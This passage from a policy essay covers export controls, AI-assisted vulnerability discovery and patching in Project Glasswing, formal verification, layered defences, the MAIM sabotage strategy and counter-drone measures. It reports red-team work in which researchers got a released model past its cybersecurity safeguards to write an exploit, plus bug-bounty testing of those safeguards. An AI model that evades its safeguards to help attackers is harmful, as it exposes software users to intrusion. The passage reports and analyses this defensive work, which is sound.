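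Biological equipment presents a harder choice, because a fermentation tank that could produce a weapon can also produce a vaccine. If exporters refuse to sell such equipment to poorer countries, those countries will depend on foreign vaccines in an epidemic. Helping them make vaccines reassures rivals, but it also spreads equipment and skills that exporters would prefer to keep from weapons programmes. Finished vaccines raise much less concern and can go almost anywhere. Exporters could approve the sale of factories on condition that the buyer admits foreign scientists and publishes its work. Gallagher and colleagues found similar cooperative arrangements more durable than refusal.

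Using export controls now can also make them less effective later. After the United States held up the sale of a supercomputer to India in the 1980s, India built its own, and American refusals then mattered less. A government that restricts a technology for a small trade advantage may have no leverage left when a real danger appears.

A control is most likely to help defences when it covers a scarce physical item that attackers need and that defenders can either do without or get quickly through an exemption. Legislators could require officials to publish how many months of delay they expect from each control, which defences should be prepared in that time, and who is paying for those defences. If nobody is paying, legislators should fund the defences or reconsider the control.

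## Defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks

Export controls give defenders time, but people who protect software often need the restricted capability to use that time well. The surest way to find a program's flaws before attackers do is to search it with tools as good as theirs. Such tools are a hard case for the second half of the fourth premise, that defences do not help attackers, because a list of flaws to repair also shows attackers how to break in.

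### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A security flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its owner never intended, such as read private files or take over the machine. To fix one, someone must find it, a specialist must confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is, and the program's developers must write a correction, called a patch. Users remain exposed until they install the patch.

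Attackers have less to do than defenders. They find a flaw, or read about one, and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. The exploit works on anyone who has not installed the patch, and one victim may be enough. The patch can even help attackers, since comparing the old and new versions of a program shows what the developers changed. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program, and each month half of those still exposed install the patch. After three months, 1,250 are still open to a publicly known attack.

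People who find software flaws usually wait before publishing them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, follows the industry's convention of publishing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if the developers finish one sooner. But attackers are getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to the security firm VulnCheck (cited in Lichtenberg, *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter*, 2026). The delay is much shorter when somebody publishes working demonstration code. CrowdStrike, another security firm, found that 88 per cent of attacks using such code came within 48 hours of its release.

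AI can help both attackers and developers find software flaws faster, so it matters a great deal who gets the best tool first. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a new tool can find 90 of them. If attackers get the tool first, they have 90 ways in. If the developers get it first and every user installs the patches, attackers who later run the same tool find nothing. But an attacker with a different tool, which has a one in ten chance of spotting each of the ten remaining flaws, has about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one.

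### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders this kind of head start with its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to release the model generally.

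The partners could use the model to search for and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations. The partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

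One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and would have let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had patched both before Anthropic described them.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its May update gives figures for each stage of that work:

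| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Specialists had checked | 1,752 |
| Specialists confirmed as real and this severe | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported to the developers | 530 |
| Developers had patched | 75 |

Some of the 530 reported flaws went to developers unchecked, at the developers' request. Only about one in seven of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic pointed out that the 90 days were far from over and that developers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, but it also admitted that it was adding to the strain on an already overloaded system. Many open-source developers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down.

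Outsiders disagreed about how much of this was due to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes exploiting flaws from finding them. It combines about 15 tests, mostly of exploitation, and estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. In May, serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 262 per cent above their 2025 level, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, heavily checked code that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which both save human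 time. The curl result is encouraging for defenders because it suggests that repeated searching can leave later attackers with little to find.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When a dangerous request concerns cybersecurity, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious, knowing that they would also catch some harmless requests. It also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Vetted defenders received Claude Mythos 5, which is the same model without the cybersecurity safeguards. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty did not find a universal technique for defeating the safeguards, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in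 a short trial.

Three days later the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write a demonstration exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to techniques like those the Amazon researchers used, so holding models to that standard would stop nearly all new releases.

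The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government had approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some American defenders on 26 June, while foreign partners waited longer. A control aimed at attackers had again slowed defenders, though the damage was probably small because they could all still use other models.

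Glasswing combined access control with denial by restricting the model, repairing software and then releasing a similar model. In practice the stages overlapped, as the general release came nine weeks after the project began, sooner than the 90 days the industry normally allows for repairing a single flaw. The release therefore depended on the classifiers at least as much as on finished repairs. A stricter plan would have tied the release to the share of serious flaws that users had patched, but the company would then have risked waiting while competitors released their own models.

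### When other developers catch up

Restrictions on one company's model gain time only until competitors have comparable models. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have them within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. OpenAI may already have caught up. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in mid-May that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws and writing exploits. However, Epoch AI considered the standard GPT-5.5 much weaker at exploits, and warned that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests too easy to show a difference between the models.

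Open-weight models are a bigger problem because anyone can download them, retrain them to remove their safeguards and run them privately, where nobody can read a user's requests or suspend him. Chinese companies publish many of their models in this form. Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models lag the best American ones by four to 14 months. If that lag also applies to hacking, a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August 2026 and June 2027. From then on, classifiers on American models would stop only the attackers who kept using those models. The lasting benefit of the restriction would be the patches that users had installed by then.

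The evidence from autumn 2026 does not yet show a disaster. The number of flaws published during the year passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. But Lichtenberg reports little increase in urgent flaws, those that attackers are using or probably soon will. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) notes that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the flood of patches had peaked. Some practitioners had expected this. Isaac Evans, head of the security firm Semgrep, said in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) that Mythos was a real technical advance but the reaction went beyond the evidence.

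Most of that evidence dates from when the best models were still behind safeguards, so it is a poor basis for predicting what will happen once they are not. Successful intrusions may also stay hidden for months. Several US agencies suffered attacks in November, and according to Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026), sources told reporters of a breach in the Air Force's main cloud platform.

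### Proving that a kind of flaw is absent

Patching never ends, because developers keep writing new code and cannot tell how many old flaws remain. Some software can avoid this cycle through **formal verification**, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. The proof covers every input its assumptions allow, including those that nobody thought to test. A computer checks each step, so users do not have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

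Formal verification used to take too long for most software projects. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and a start-up called Theorem used Claude to write proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Claude also found and fixed some bugs, including ones that had gone undetected for years.

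The libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds them huge numbers of varied inputs through small test programs and watches for crashes. The proofs cover 239 of the entry points these tests use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failure of the checks programmers write into their code. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

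Memory errors are worth excluding because attackers have long used them to take control of computers. A typical attack uses a damaged file, such as an image, that makes a program write data where it should not. The proofs rule out some attacks of this kind and leave others open:

| Attack | Do the proofs exclude it? |
|---|---|
| A file under 64 megabytes that corrupts memory through a proved entry point | Yes, if the real system behaves like the model |
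| A larger file, or one that reaches code the test program never runs | No |
| The same file on another type of processor, or in a program that runs several tasks at once | No |
| A mistake in the program's logic, such as accepting a forged certificate | No, because the program need not crash |
| A stolen password or a deceived employee | No |

The gap in the fourth row is serious. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge certificates and run a convincing copy of a bank's website. Someone would have had to state precisely which certificates the library should accept, and then prove that it accepts no others, to rule out that flaw.

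Writing the specification, the statement of what a program should do, is now the hardest part of formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficulty moves to choosing the right specification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) says Claude's proofs run to a billion lines. A computer can check them all, but people still have to decide whether the property proved is the one they need.

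Unlike most of the defences discussed so far, a correct proof that no harmful input exists remains just as effective after publication, because it gives attackers no flaw to exploit, whereas a patch reveals the flaw it repairs. The proof is also a very credible signal, because a hostile government can run the checker on its own computers without having to trust the defender. Repeated attempts do not help the attacker either, because the probability p that any attempt succeeds is zero.

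An attacker may read the proofs to find which code they don't cover, and attack that instead. This is displacement again, and the remedy is to verify more code, starting with the parts that face the internet. Verified code also has to reach users. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists slow adoption as a barrier, alongside missing tools and high costs. AI will help less when an organisation is reluctant to replace software it has used for 20 years.

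### Whether denial deters hackers

All these measures make attacks fail more often, but scholars disagree about whether they discourage anyone from trying. Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) that whether deterrence works depends on who the attacker is and what he wants, and that denial, one of several means he considered, works better on lesser attackers than on major states. A criminal who wants money can choose an easier victim, while an intelligence service that wants one ministry's files has to get into that ministry and has the resources to keep trying.

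Nye thought that comparisons with nuclear weapons had misled people. The United States aims to prevent every nuclear attack, but it treats much hostile activity online more like crime, which it deters imperfectly. By that standard, a defence can succeed even if millions of attempts continue.

Even a major state has reason to hesitate before planning a cyberattack for the first day of a war, because the victim may patch the flaw it relies on before then and the attackers may misjudge how far the effects will spread. Faster patching makes such plans less reliable, so it may deter a state from depending on a large cyberattack, even though the same state continues to spy every day.

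Richard Harknett, who helped to devise the doctrine behind defend forward, replied to Nye that deterrence is the wrong framework. Deterrence aims to prevent an action from starting, but rivals connected by computer networks are constantly probing one another, so there is no quiet period for a threat or a defence to preserve.

Harknett's description fits espionage and petty disruption, where each attempt takes few resources and failure has minor consequences. It fits major attacks on power or water supplies less well. Officials had warned of such attacks since the 1990s, yet the worst power-grid attack in Nye's list, in 2015, cut off about 225,000 Ukrainian customers for three to six hours. Attackers clearly hold back from some attacks, but nobody can say how much of that restraint comes from defences, since fear of retaliation, technical difficulty and lack of motive would have the same effect.

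AI agents can carry out many steps of an attack without a person directing each one. An agent that does not weigh consequences can be stopped but not deterred. The threat of prison does not affect it, so S in the earlier model is zero for the agent itself, and it may keep attacking a hopeless target until its money runs out or someone switches it off. Some agents may drop difficult targets to save computing time, which looks like deterrence by denial, but defenders cannot count on this. Deterrence therefore has to work on the people who launch the agents. If nobody intended an agent's attack, only defences and the developer's controls can help.

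### What defenders need besides better tools

Early access worked well enough in Glasswing to repeat, but Anthropic alone decided who received it. In June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It chose them largely because a successful attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In October it moved to a three-level access system, for which security professionals can apply. Governments could ask every leading developer to run such a scheme under published criteria, and could exempt vetted defenders from emergency restrictions like those of June.

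Wider access also increases the risk of misuse. If each organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of letting an attacker use its account, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 63 per cent with 200. The developer can close a stolen account, which limits the damage as long as the model stays on the developer's computers.

Coordinated disclosure, in which researchers privately tell developers about a vulnerability before telling the public, keeps defensive research from helping attackers. Outsiders normally have to trust that the undisclosed findings exist. Anthropic (2026) reduces the need for trust by publishing a cryptographic hash of each finding, a short string of characters computed from it. Nobody can reconstruct the finding from the hash, but when the company later publishes the details, anyone can check that they match. The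 company never deletes a hash, even for a finding it withdraws, so readers can see how many of its claims did not hold up.

Developers also need to know which reported flaws to deal with first. The US government's Gold Eagle programme is meant to coordinate work on the flaws that AI finds. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said officials had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations set priorities.

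Patches do not protect a company that does not install them, and its negligence can harm its customers and anyone connected to its network. This is a good argument for a legal duty to install patches, but a short deadline for every patch would be a mistake. Patches need testing, and hospitals cannot restart their equipment whenever a supplier wishes. Lichtenberg describes a series of failures in November 2026, most of which happened while someone was changing or repairing a system. Microsoft traced an outage of nearly 24 hours to a bug in an update from July.

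A duty to patch could cover only the flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix a list of such flaws by set dates. The number of these flaws has grown much more slowly than the total number of known flaws, so a similar rule for power companies and banks would be manageable. Organisations that could not patch in time would have to disconnect the system or protect it another way.

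Many organisations would need help to comply. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with the flaws that Mythos found, according to Hendrix and Faler. A rural hospital or a small water company cannot do that. Criminals who find the banks too difficult will turn to these easier victims, so better defences at rich organisations may increase the danger for the rest. Public money could pay for shared security teams that install and test patches for many small organisations. Open-source developers also need support. Repairs had become the bottleneck, but Anthropic's $4 million in donations was small compared with the $100 million it set aside for using the model.

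Law enforcement adds the threat of punishment, which works better against criminals, including those who launch AI agents, than against foreign spies. Investigations are slow, and first impressions can be wrong. After thieves took 76 million addresses from JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but Nye recounts that by 2015 the US Justice Department had identified a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. Records of how customers use AI models can help investigators, but Anthropic stores data for 30 days, which may be too short for a case that takes years unless police request the records quickly. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machine leaves no such records with a developer, so police will have to find him through payments, stolen goods and informants, as they find other criminals.

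## Proposals for combining the measures, and how to choose among them

Most plans for governing dangerous technologies depend on some measures to back up others that fail. For example, police can catch a criminal through his payments after controls on AI models have failed to stop him. The plans differ in which measure they rely on most, partly because their designers had different attackers in mind.

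### Pearson's web and its successors

In 1993 Graham Pearson, who ran Britain's chemical and biological defence establishment at Porton Down, proposed a "web of deterrence" against chemical and biological weapons. He thought no arms control agreement was certain to work, so he wanted to back up arms control with broad export controls, protective measures, and determined responses to anyone who acquired or used the weapons. In *A Web of Prevention*, Feakes, Rappert and McLeish (2007) trace how the British government took up the idea. In 2002 the Foreign Office still described a similar set of four pillars as the core of its policy.

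Pearson designed his web with states in mind, and each part makes up for a weakness in another. A treaty gives governments an agreed rule to enforce, export controls slow a country that cheats, and protection reduces what it gains by cheating. By the late 1990s he was also thinking about terrorists and regional wars, and he renamed the idea a "web of reassurance". The new version added controls on who may handle, store and transfer dangerous pathogens. These matter because export controls don't restrict a scientist who already works in a laboratory that holds them.

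Governments found it hard to maintain all the measures at once. Feakes and colleagues report that international efforts in the 1990s concentrated almost exclusively on an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. When the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, diplomats lost the aim that had guided them for six years. Few people in any government had an overview of all the measures, so nobody was well placed to notice how much depended on one of them.

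Diane DiEuliis and James Giordano, who object to relying on denial alone, put more weight on stopping weapons programmes before they produce anything. They distinguish disruption, such as intercepting a programme's equipment or attacking its computers, from "diminishment", which wears down a country's capacity over years. Diminishment includes visa restrictions, sanctions on biotechnology companies and the screening of foreign investment.

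Such measures can do a lot of unintended harm. Feakes and colleagues quote Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, who warned in 2006 that if Western universities turned away Sudanese students of pathology, Sudan would lack a capable public health service when the next virus came down the Nile. DiEuliis and Giordano give no test for when a restriction does more good than harm. A reasonable test would be whether it delays weapons scientists more than it delays vaccine makers.

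### Entanglement

Joseph Nye's list for cyberspace contains punishment, denial, norms and entanglement, the last of which Pearson's web lacks. Entanglement means that two countries depend on each other so much that an attack on one also hurts the other. A government that crippled a trading partner's banks might lose export markets and the value of its own investments. These losses would follow even if nobody identified the attacker and the victim did not retaliate.

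In the model from the first section, the first attacker gains 100 from a successful attack and gives up if he puts his chance of success below 0.2. Suppose success would also cost him 60 in lost trade. A successful attack is then worth only 40 to him, and his break-even point rises to 0.5. Defences that stop slightly more than half of his attacks would now deter him, whereas before they had to stop more than four in five.

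Entanglement restrains large trading states but does very little to restrain North Korea or a terrorist group. Nye quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who was less worried about China than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Entanglement also works only against attacks that do broad economic damage, so it does not deter a spy from copying a ministry's files, which leaves trade intact.

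Other measures can weaken entanglement. Chip controls and subsidies for domestic production of medicines reduce how much China and the United States would lose from hurting each other. Governments have good reason to reduce this dependence, since a rival can exploit it, but they rarely consider that doing so also weakens an incentive for restraint.

One drawback of punishment is that proving who attacked may require the defender to reveal how it knows. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government at first held back its evidence, and many technical experts did not believe the accusation. Nye recounts that their doubts eased after a leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a sensitive source.

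### Resilience and defence in depth

The longest of the 2026 plans, *Deterrence by Resilience*, comes from Harvard's Belfer Center. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) argue that denial and punishment are increasingly inadequate for biological threats because attribution is slow and the means of attack are spreading. They want to reduce adversaries' confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage.

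This is mostly deterrence by denial under a new name. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues define denial as preventing an adversary from obtaining capabilities or achieving its objectives, and an attack from which the victim quickly recovers has probably achieved little.

The practical proposals are more original than the theory. One is a reserve of laboratories, computing power and factories, modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which American airlines agree in advance to lend aircraft to the military in an emergency. Another is a trust fund for disease monitoring, with money committed for several years and more released automatically in a crisis. This would address the cycle of panic and neglect that has closed vaccine plants in the past. Under a third, major hospitals would keep clinical trial teams ready, so that researchers could test a new treatment without first negotiating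 contracts. All three would help in a natural pandemic, so they are worth funding even if they do not deter attackers.

The plan would also restrict access by requiring developers to test advanced AI models for biological risks before release and sellers of benchtop DNA machines to check their customers. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues worry about the burden on innovation, so they would offer tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits to companies that accept independent audits. They pay less attention to how rivals will see a much larger American biodefence effort. They recommend talks on reducing risks, but their main recommendations do not include the declarations and laboratory visits that might reassure China.

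RAND, an American research organisation, published its own plan the same month. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that the plan contains nine strategies against a range of actors who might use AI to design and release a biological weapon. RAND considers the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), which appears to summarise the same plan, reports that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state programme, which governments have to deter instead.

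*Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) also calls for layered measures, and for putting them in place before anyone has demonstrated an effective AI-enabled weapon. Some take years to build, so waiting for proof of the danger would mean starting too late.

### What layers can and cannot do

Suppose a country has four independent layers of protection, each of which stops half of the attacks that reach it. Half of all attacks get past the first layer, a quarter past the second, an eighth past the third, and about 6 per cent past all four. Together, the four layers are therefore as effective as a single layer that stops about 94 per cent of attacks.

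In practice, layers are seldom independent. Suppose that in a tenth of attacks, one shared weakness defeats all four layers. Those attacks all succeed, along with 6 per cent of the others, so about 16 per cent get through.

| Defences | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Four independent layers | 6% |
| Four layers that share a weakness in 10% of cases | 16% |
| Five layers that share a weakness in 10% of cases | 13% |
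| Four layers that share a weakness in 5% of cases | 11% |

Halving the shared weakness helps more than adding a fifth layer, and no number of extra layers can bring the figure below 10 per cent. A government with a fixed budget should therefore look for weaknesses its layers share before it buys another layer. A shared weakness might be a single agency whose budget Congress can cut, or public distrust that keeps people away from both tests and vaccines. It might also be a trusted insider, because a scientist with authorised access to a pathogen does not need a chatbot's help and passes every check on customers.

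The 16 per cent is also an average. An attacker who can tell when the shared weakness is present will wait for it and then succeed every time.

Some layers do nothing against some attackers. If two of the four layers are safeguards on AI models and the screening of DNA orders, a state with its own models and laboratories can ignore both. The other two will let a quarter of its attacks through, even without a shared weakness. All four layers would deter an attacker with a break-even point of 20 per cent, with or without the shared weakness, but the remaining two would not. Nine strategies may therefore amount to only three or four against any particular attacker, and planners ought to count the effective ones separately for each attacker.

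### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry that terrorists could use AI and that a state could use it to dominate all others. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* has three parts. The first is deterrence, in which rival states discourage one another from racing to superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) by threatening to sabotage any project that comes too close. The second is nonproliferation, which keeps advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists. The third is competitiveness, which means strengthening a country's own economy and armed forces, for instance by making more chips at home.

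The first part, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), has attracted most of the criticism. It is closer to offensive disruption than to defence, and its purpose is dissuasion, or stopping a rival from building something. The threatened measures start with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If sabotage brings no further penalty, the state might as well try. Suppose superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and the project costs 10. The state will go ahead if it sees more than a 1 per cent chance of success, so sabotage has to be almost certain to work to deter it.

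*Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage can be so reliable. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Developers who discover a corrupted training run can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games the paper's author had seen, sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. A saboteur who needs more than delay would have to threaten targets other than AI, which is deterrence by punishment between nuclear powers.

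Critics also doubt that either side would know when to act. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has no equivalent. AI progress is gradual, and MIRI adds that even developers often cannot predict what their next model can do. A foreign intelligence service would have even more trouble predicting this.

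Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. They note that American generals have not specified which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. This is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Their suggested red line, fully automated AI research, is more helpful. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

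They reply to Rehman that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state, because it can make the state spend money on protecting its data centres and steer it towards less risky methods. That is plausible, but it is a much smaller benefit than preventing superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly expects sabotage to slow AI progress only temporarily. It also warns that if developers make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains.

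Two parts of the strategy conflict, because nonproliferation requires developers to protect their models from thieves, while MAIM requires rival states to be able to see into the same projects and sabotage them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that security would have to be strong enough to keep out non-state groups and weak enough to let governments in. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists policies that would suit supporters of MAIM, including not seeking the highest level of cybersecurity and building data centres in remote places so that sabotage kills fewer people. The 1972 treaty on missile defence was similar in that each side agreed to remain vulnerable. Unlike gaps in missile defence, however, weak cybersecurity could also help terrorists, who could steal a model over the internet but not a warhead.

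Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three steps. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance that it would then sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Their product is about 25 per cent. These are personal estimates, but anyone who wants to rely on MAIM has to believe the chances are much higher.

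Two other proposals depend less on knowing how close a rival is to superintelligence. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) proposes making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win or slow the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurance. The rideout strategy could begin without an agreement with China, but it offers little to people whose main fear is that AI will escape human control, because it would not slow anyone down.

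### The case that defences will not be enough

Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, are pessimistic about any strategy that lets powerful AI spread and relies on defensive technology to contain the harm. The defences would have to be good enough in every domain where AI could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and they expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to remain much easier to make than to defend against. The threat of retaliation will not make up for inadequate defences, because some attackers will be willing to die. Barnett and Scher would rather build the means to halt frontier AI development worldwide, and then halt it.

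Suppose there are ten such domains, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of an adequate defence. The chance that all ten are adequately defended is only 35 per cent. Their requirement therefore looks very hard to meet, but this calculation overstates the danger, because an undefended domain leads to disaster only if somebody has the skill and the wish to exploit it. Barnett and Scher allow that accelerating defences may avoid some risks.

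The halt they prefer also has to work almost everywhere. It is a very broad access control, and it becomes harder to enforce as computing gets cheaper. The argument is still a good guide to where access controls should be strictest. Software may eventually become secure enough for powerful hacking tools to circulate fairly freely, but nobody can patch a human body, so biological capabilities will probably need restrictions for longer.

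The proposals compare as follows:

| Proposal | What carries the main load | Mainly against | Side effects it tries to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's web | Arms control, backed by three other measures | States, and later terrorists too | Overconfidence in a single treaty |
| Nye's four mechanisms | Whichever suits the attacker | States and criminals online | Escalation, by not relying on retaliation alone |
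| DiEuliis and Giordano's toolkit | Disrupting and diminishing weapons programmes | States and skilled small groups | Secrecy and harm to science, though without a test for either |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Threats of sabotage, with nonproliferation | Rival states, and terrorists | Escalation, through agreed steps and inspections |
| *Deterrence by Resilience* | Detection, response and recovery | Any biological attacker | Burdens on innovation |
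| RAND's nine strategies | Access controls for individuals, deterrence for states | Users of AI-enabled biological weapons | Gaps left by any single safeguard |

### Five questions for choosing a mix

The disagreements are smaller than they look, because much of the difference comes from which attacker each proposal is meant to deter. A government could start by choosing the attacker and work through five questions.

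1. Who is the attacker, and what does he want? The answer gives a rough break-even point, and shows whether punishment, entanglement or norms can raise it.
2. How far can affordable defences reduce his chance of success? If they can push it below the break-even point, denial can carry the main load. Otherwise they still save lives, but another measure has to do the deterring.
3. What will he do instead? If the next-best weapon is as harmful, the government needs a broader defence or a restriction on that weapon too.
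4. How will rivals read the defence? If it would also help its owner to attack safely, it should come with declarations, visits or agreed limits.
5. How long can anyone limit access to the weapon? A few years may be enough to build defences. If the means are already everywhere, money for controls is better spent elsewhere.

A separate pass is needed for each type of attacker, since a single answer for all of them would hide the differences that matter.

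### Small armed drones

Small drones are a good test because armies, armed groups and individuals all use them. Ukraine and Russia each use enormous numbers of racing-style drones that carry explosives and cost a few hundred dollars each. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought drones over Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In 2018, drones carrying explosives blew up near Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a speech.

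Those attackers want different things. An army at war wants to destroy equipment cheaply and will accept many failures. An armed group wants to harm a stronger enemy and show that it can do so. An individual usually has one target and one chance to attack it.

Defences already stop most drones on the battlefield. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, depending on the place and the pilot's skill. They still thought drones accounted for about two-thirds of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed. If each drone costs $500, an army would spend $1,250 to $2,500 for each one that reached its target. A defence would have to stop 99 per cent of them to raise that cost to $50,000, which could still be cheap if the target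 is a tank. Denial therefore saves many soldiers' lives without deterring an army from using drones.

An individual with one drone has more reason to be put off by an 80 per cent chance of failure, but most crowds have no such protection, so he can attack one of those instead. A group can also send several drones at once. If a defence stops nine in ten drones, a group that sends ten will get at least one through about 65 per cent of the time. Good defences make sense around airports, power stations and large events, but no country can afford them everywhere.

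American federal law limits who may use counter-drone equipment. It treats a drone as an aircraft, which makes shooting one down a crime in most circumstances, and it bans most jamming because a jammer can also interfere with telephones and navigation. Only a few federal departments had permission to bring drones down until December 2025, when Congress extended it to state and local police with suitable training. A drone can cross a stadium's car park in less time than it takes to telephone a supervisor, so detection, clear rules about who decides, and regular practice may now be worth more than better interceptors.

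Attackers have adapted quickly. Many drones depend on a radio link that jamming can cut. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones connected to the pilot by a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot affect. Russia and Ukraine have also fitted some drones with software that keeps them on course towards a target after the link fails. In June 2025 Ukraine avoided Russia's long-range air defences by hiding 117 drones in lorries and launching them close to air bases, some of which were thousands of kilometres from the front. A terrorist who gives up on drones can use a simpler weapon, such as a vehicle or a gun, and these have often killed more people. Security at a public event should therefore cover the entrances as well as the airspace.

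Rivals have little reason to fear most counter-drone defences. A net over a road or a jammer beside a power station protects a small area and does not shield a country from retaliation. Interceptor drones are more ambiguous, because a factory that makes them could also make attack drones. But many countries produce attack drones openly, so interceptors add little alarm, and no treaty is needed to limit any of these defences.

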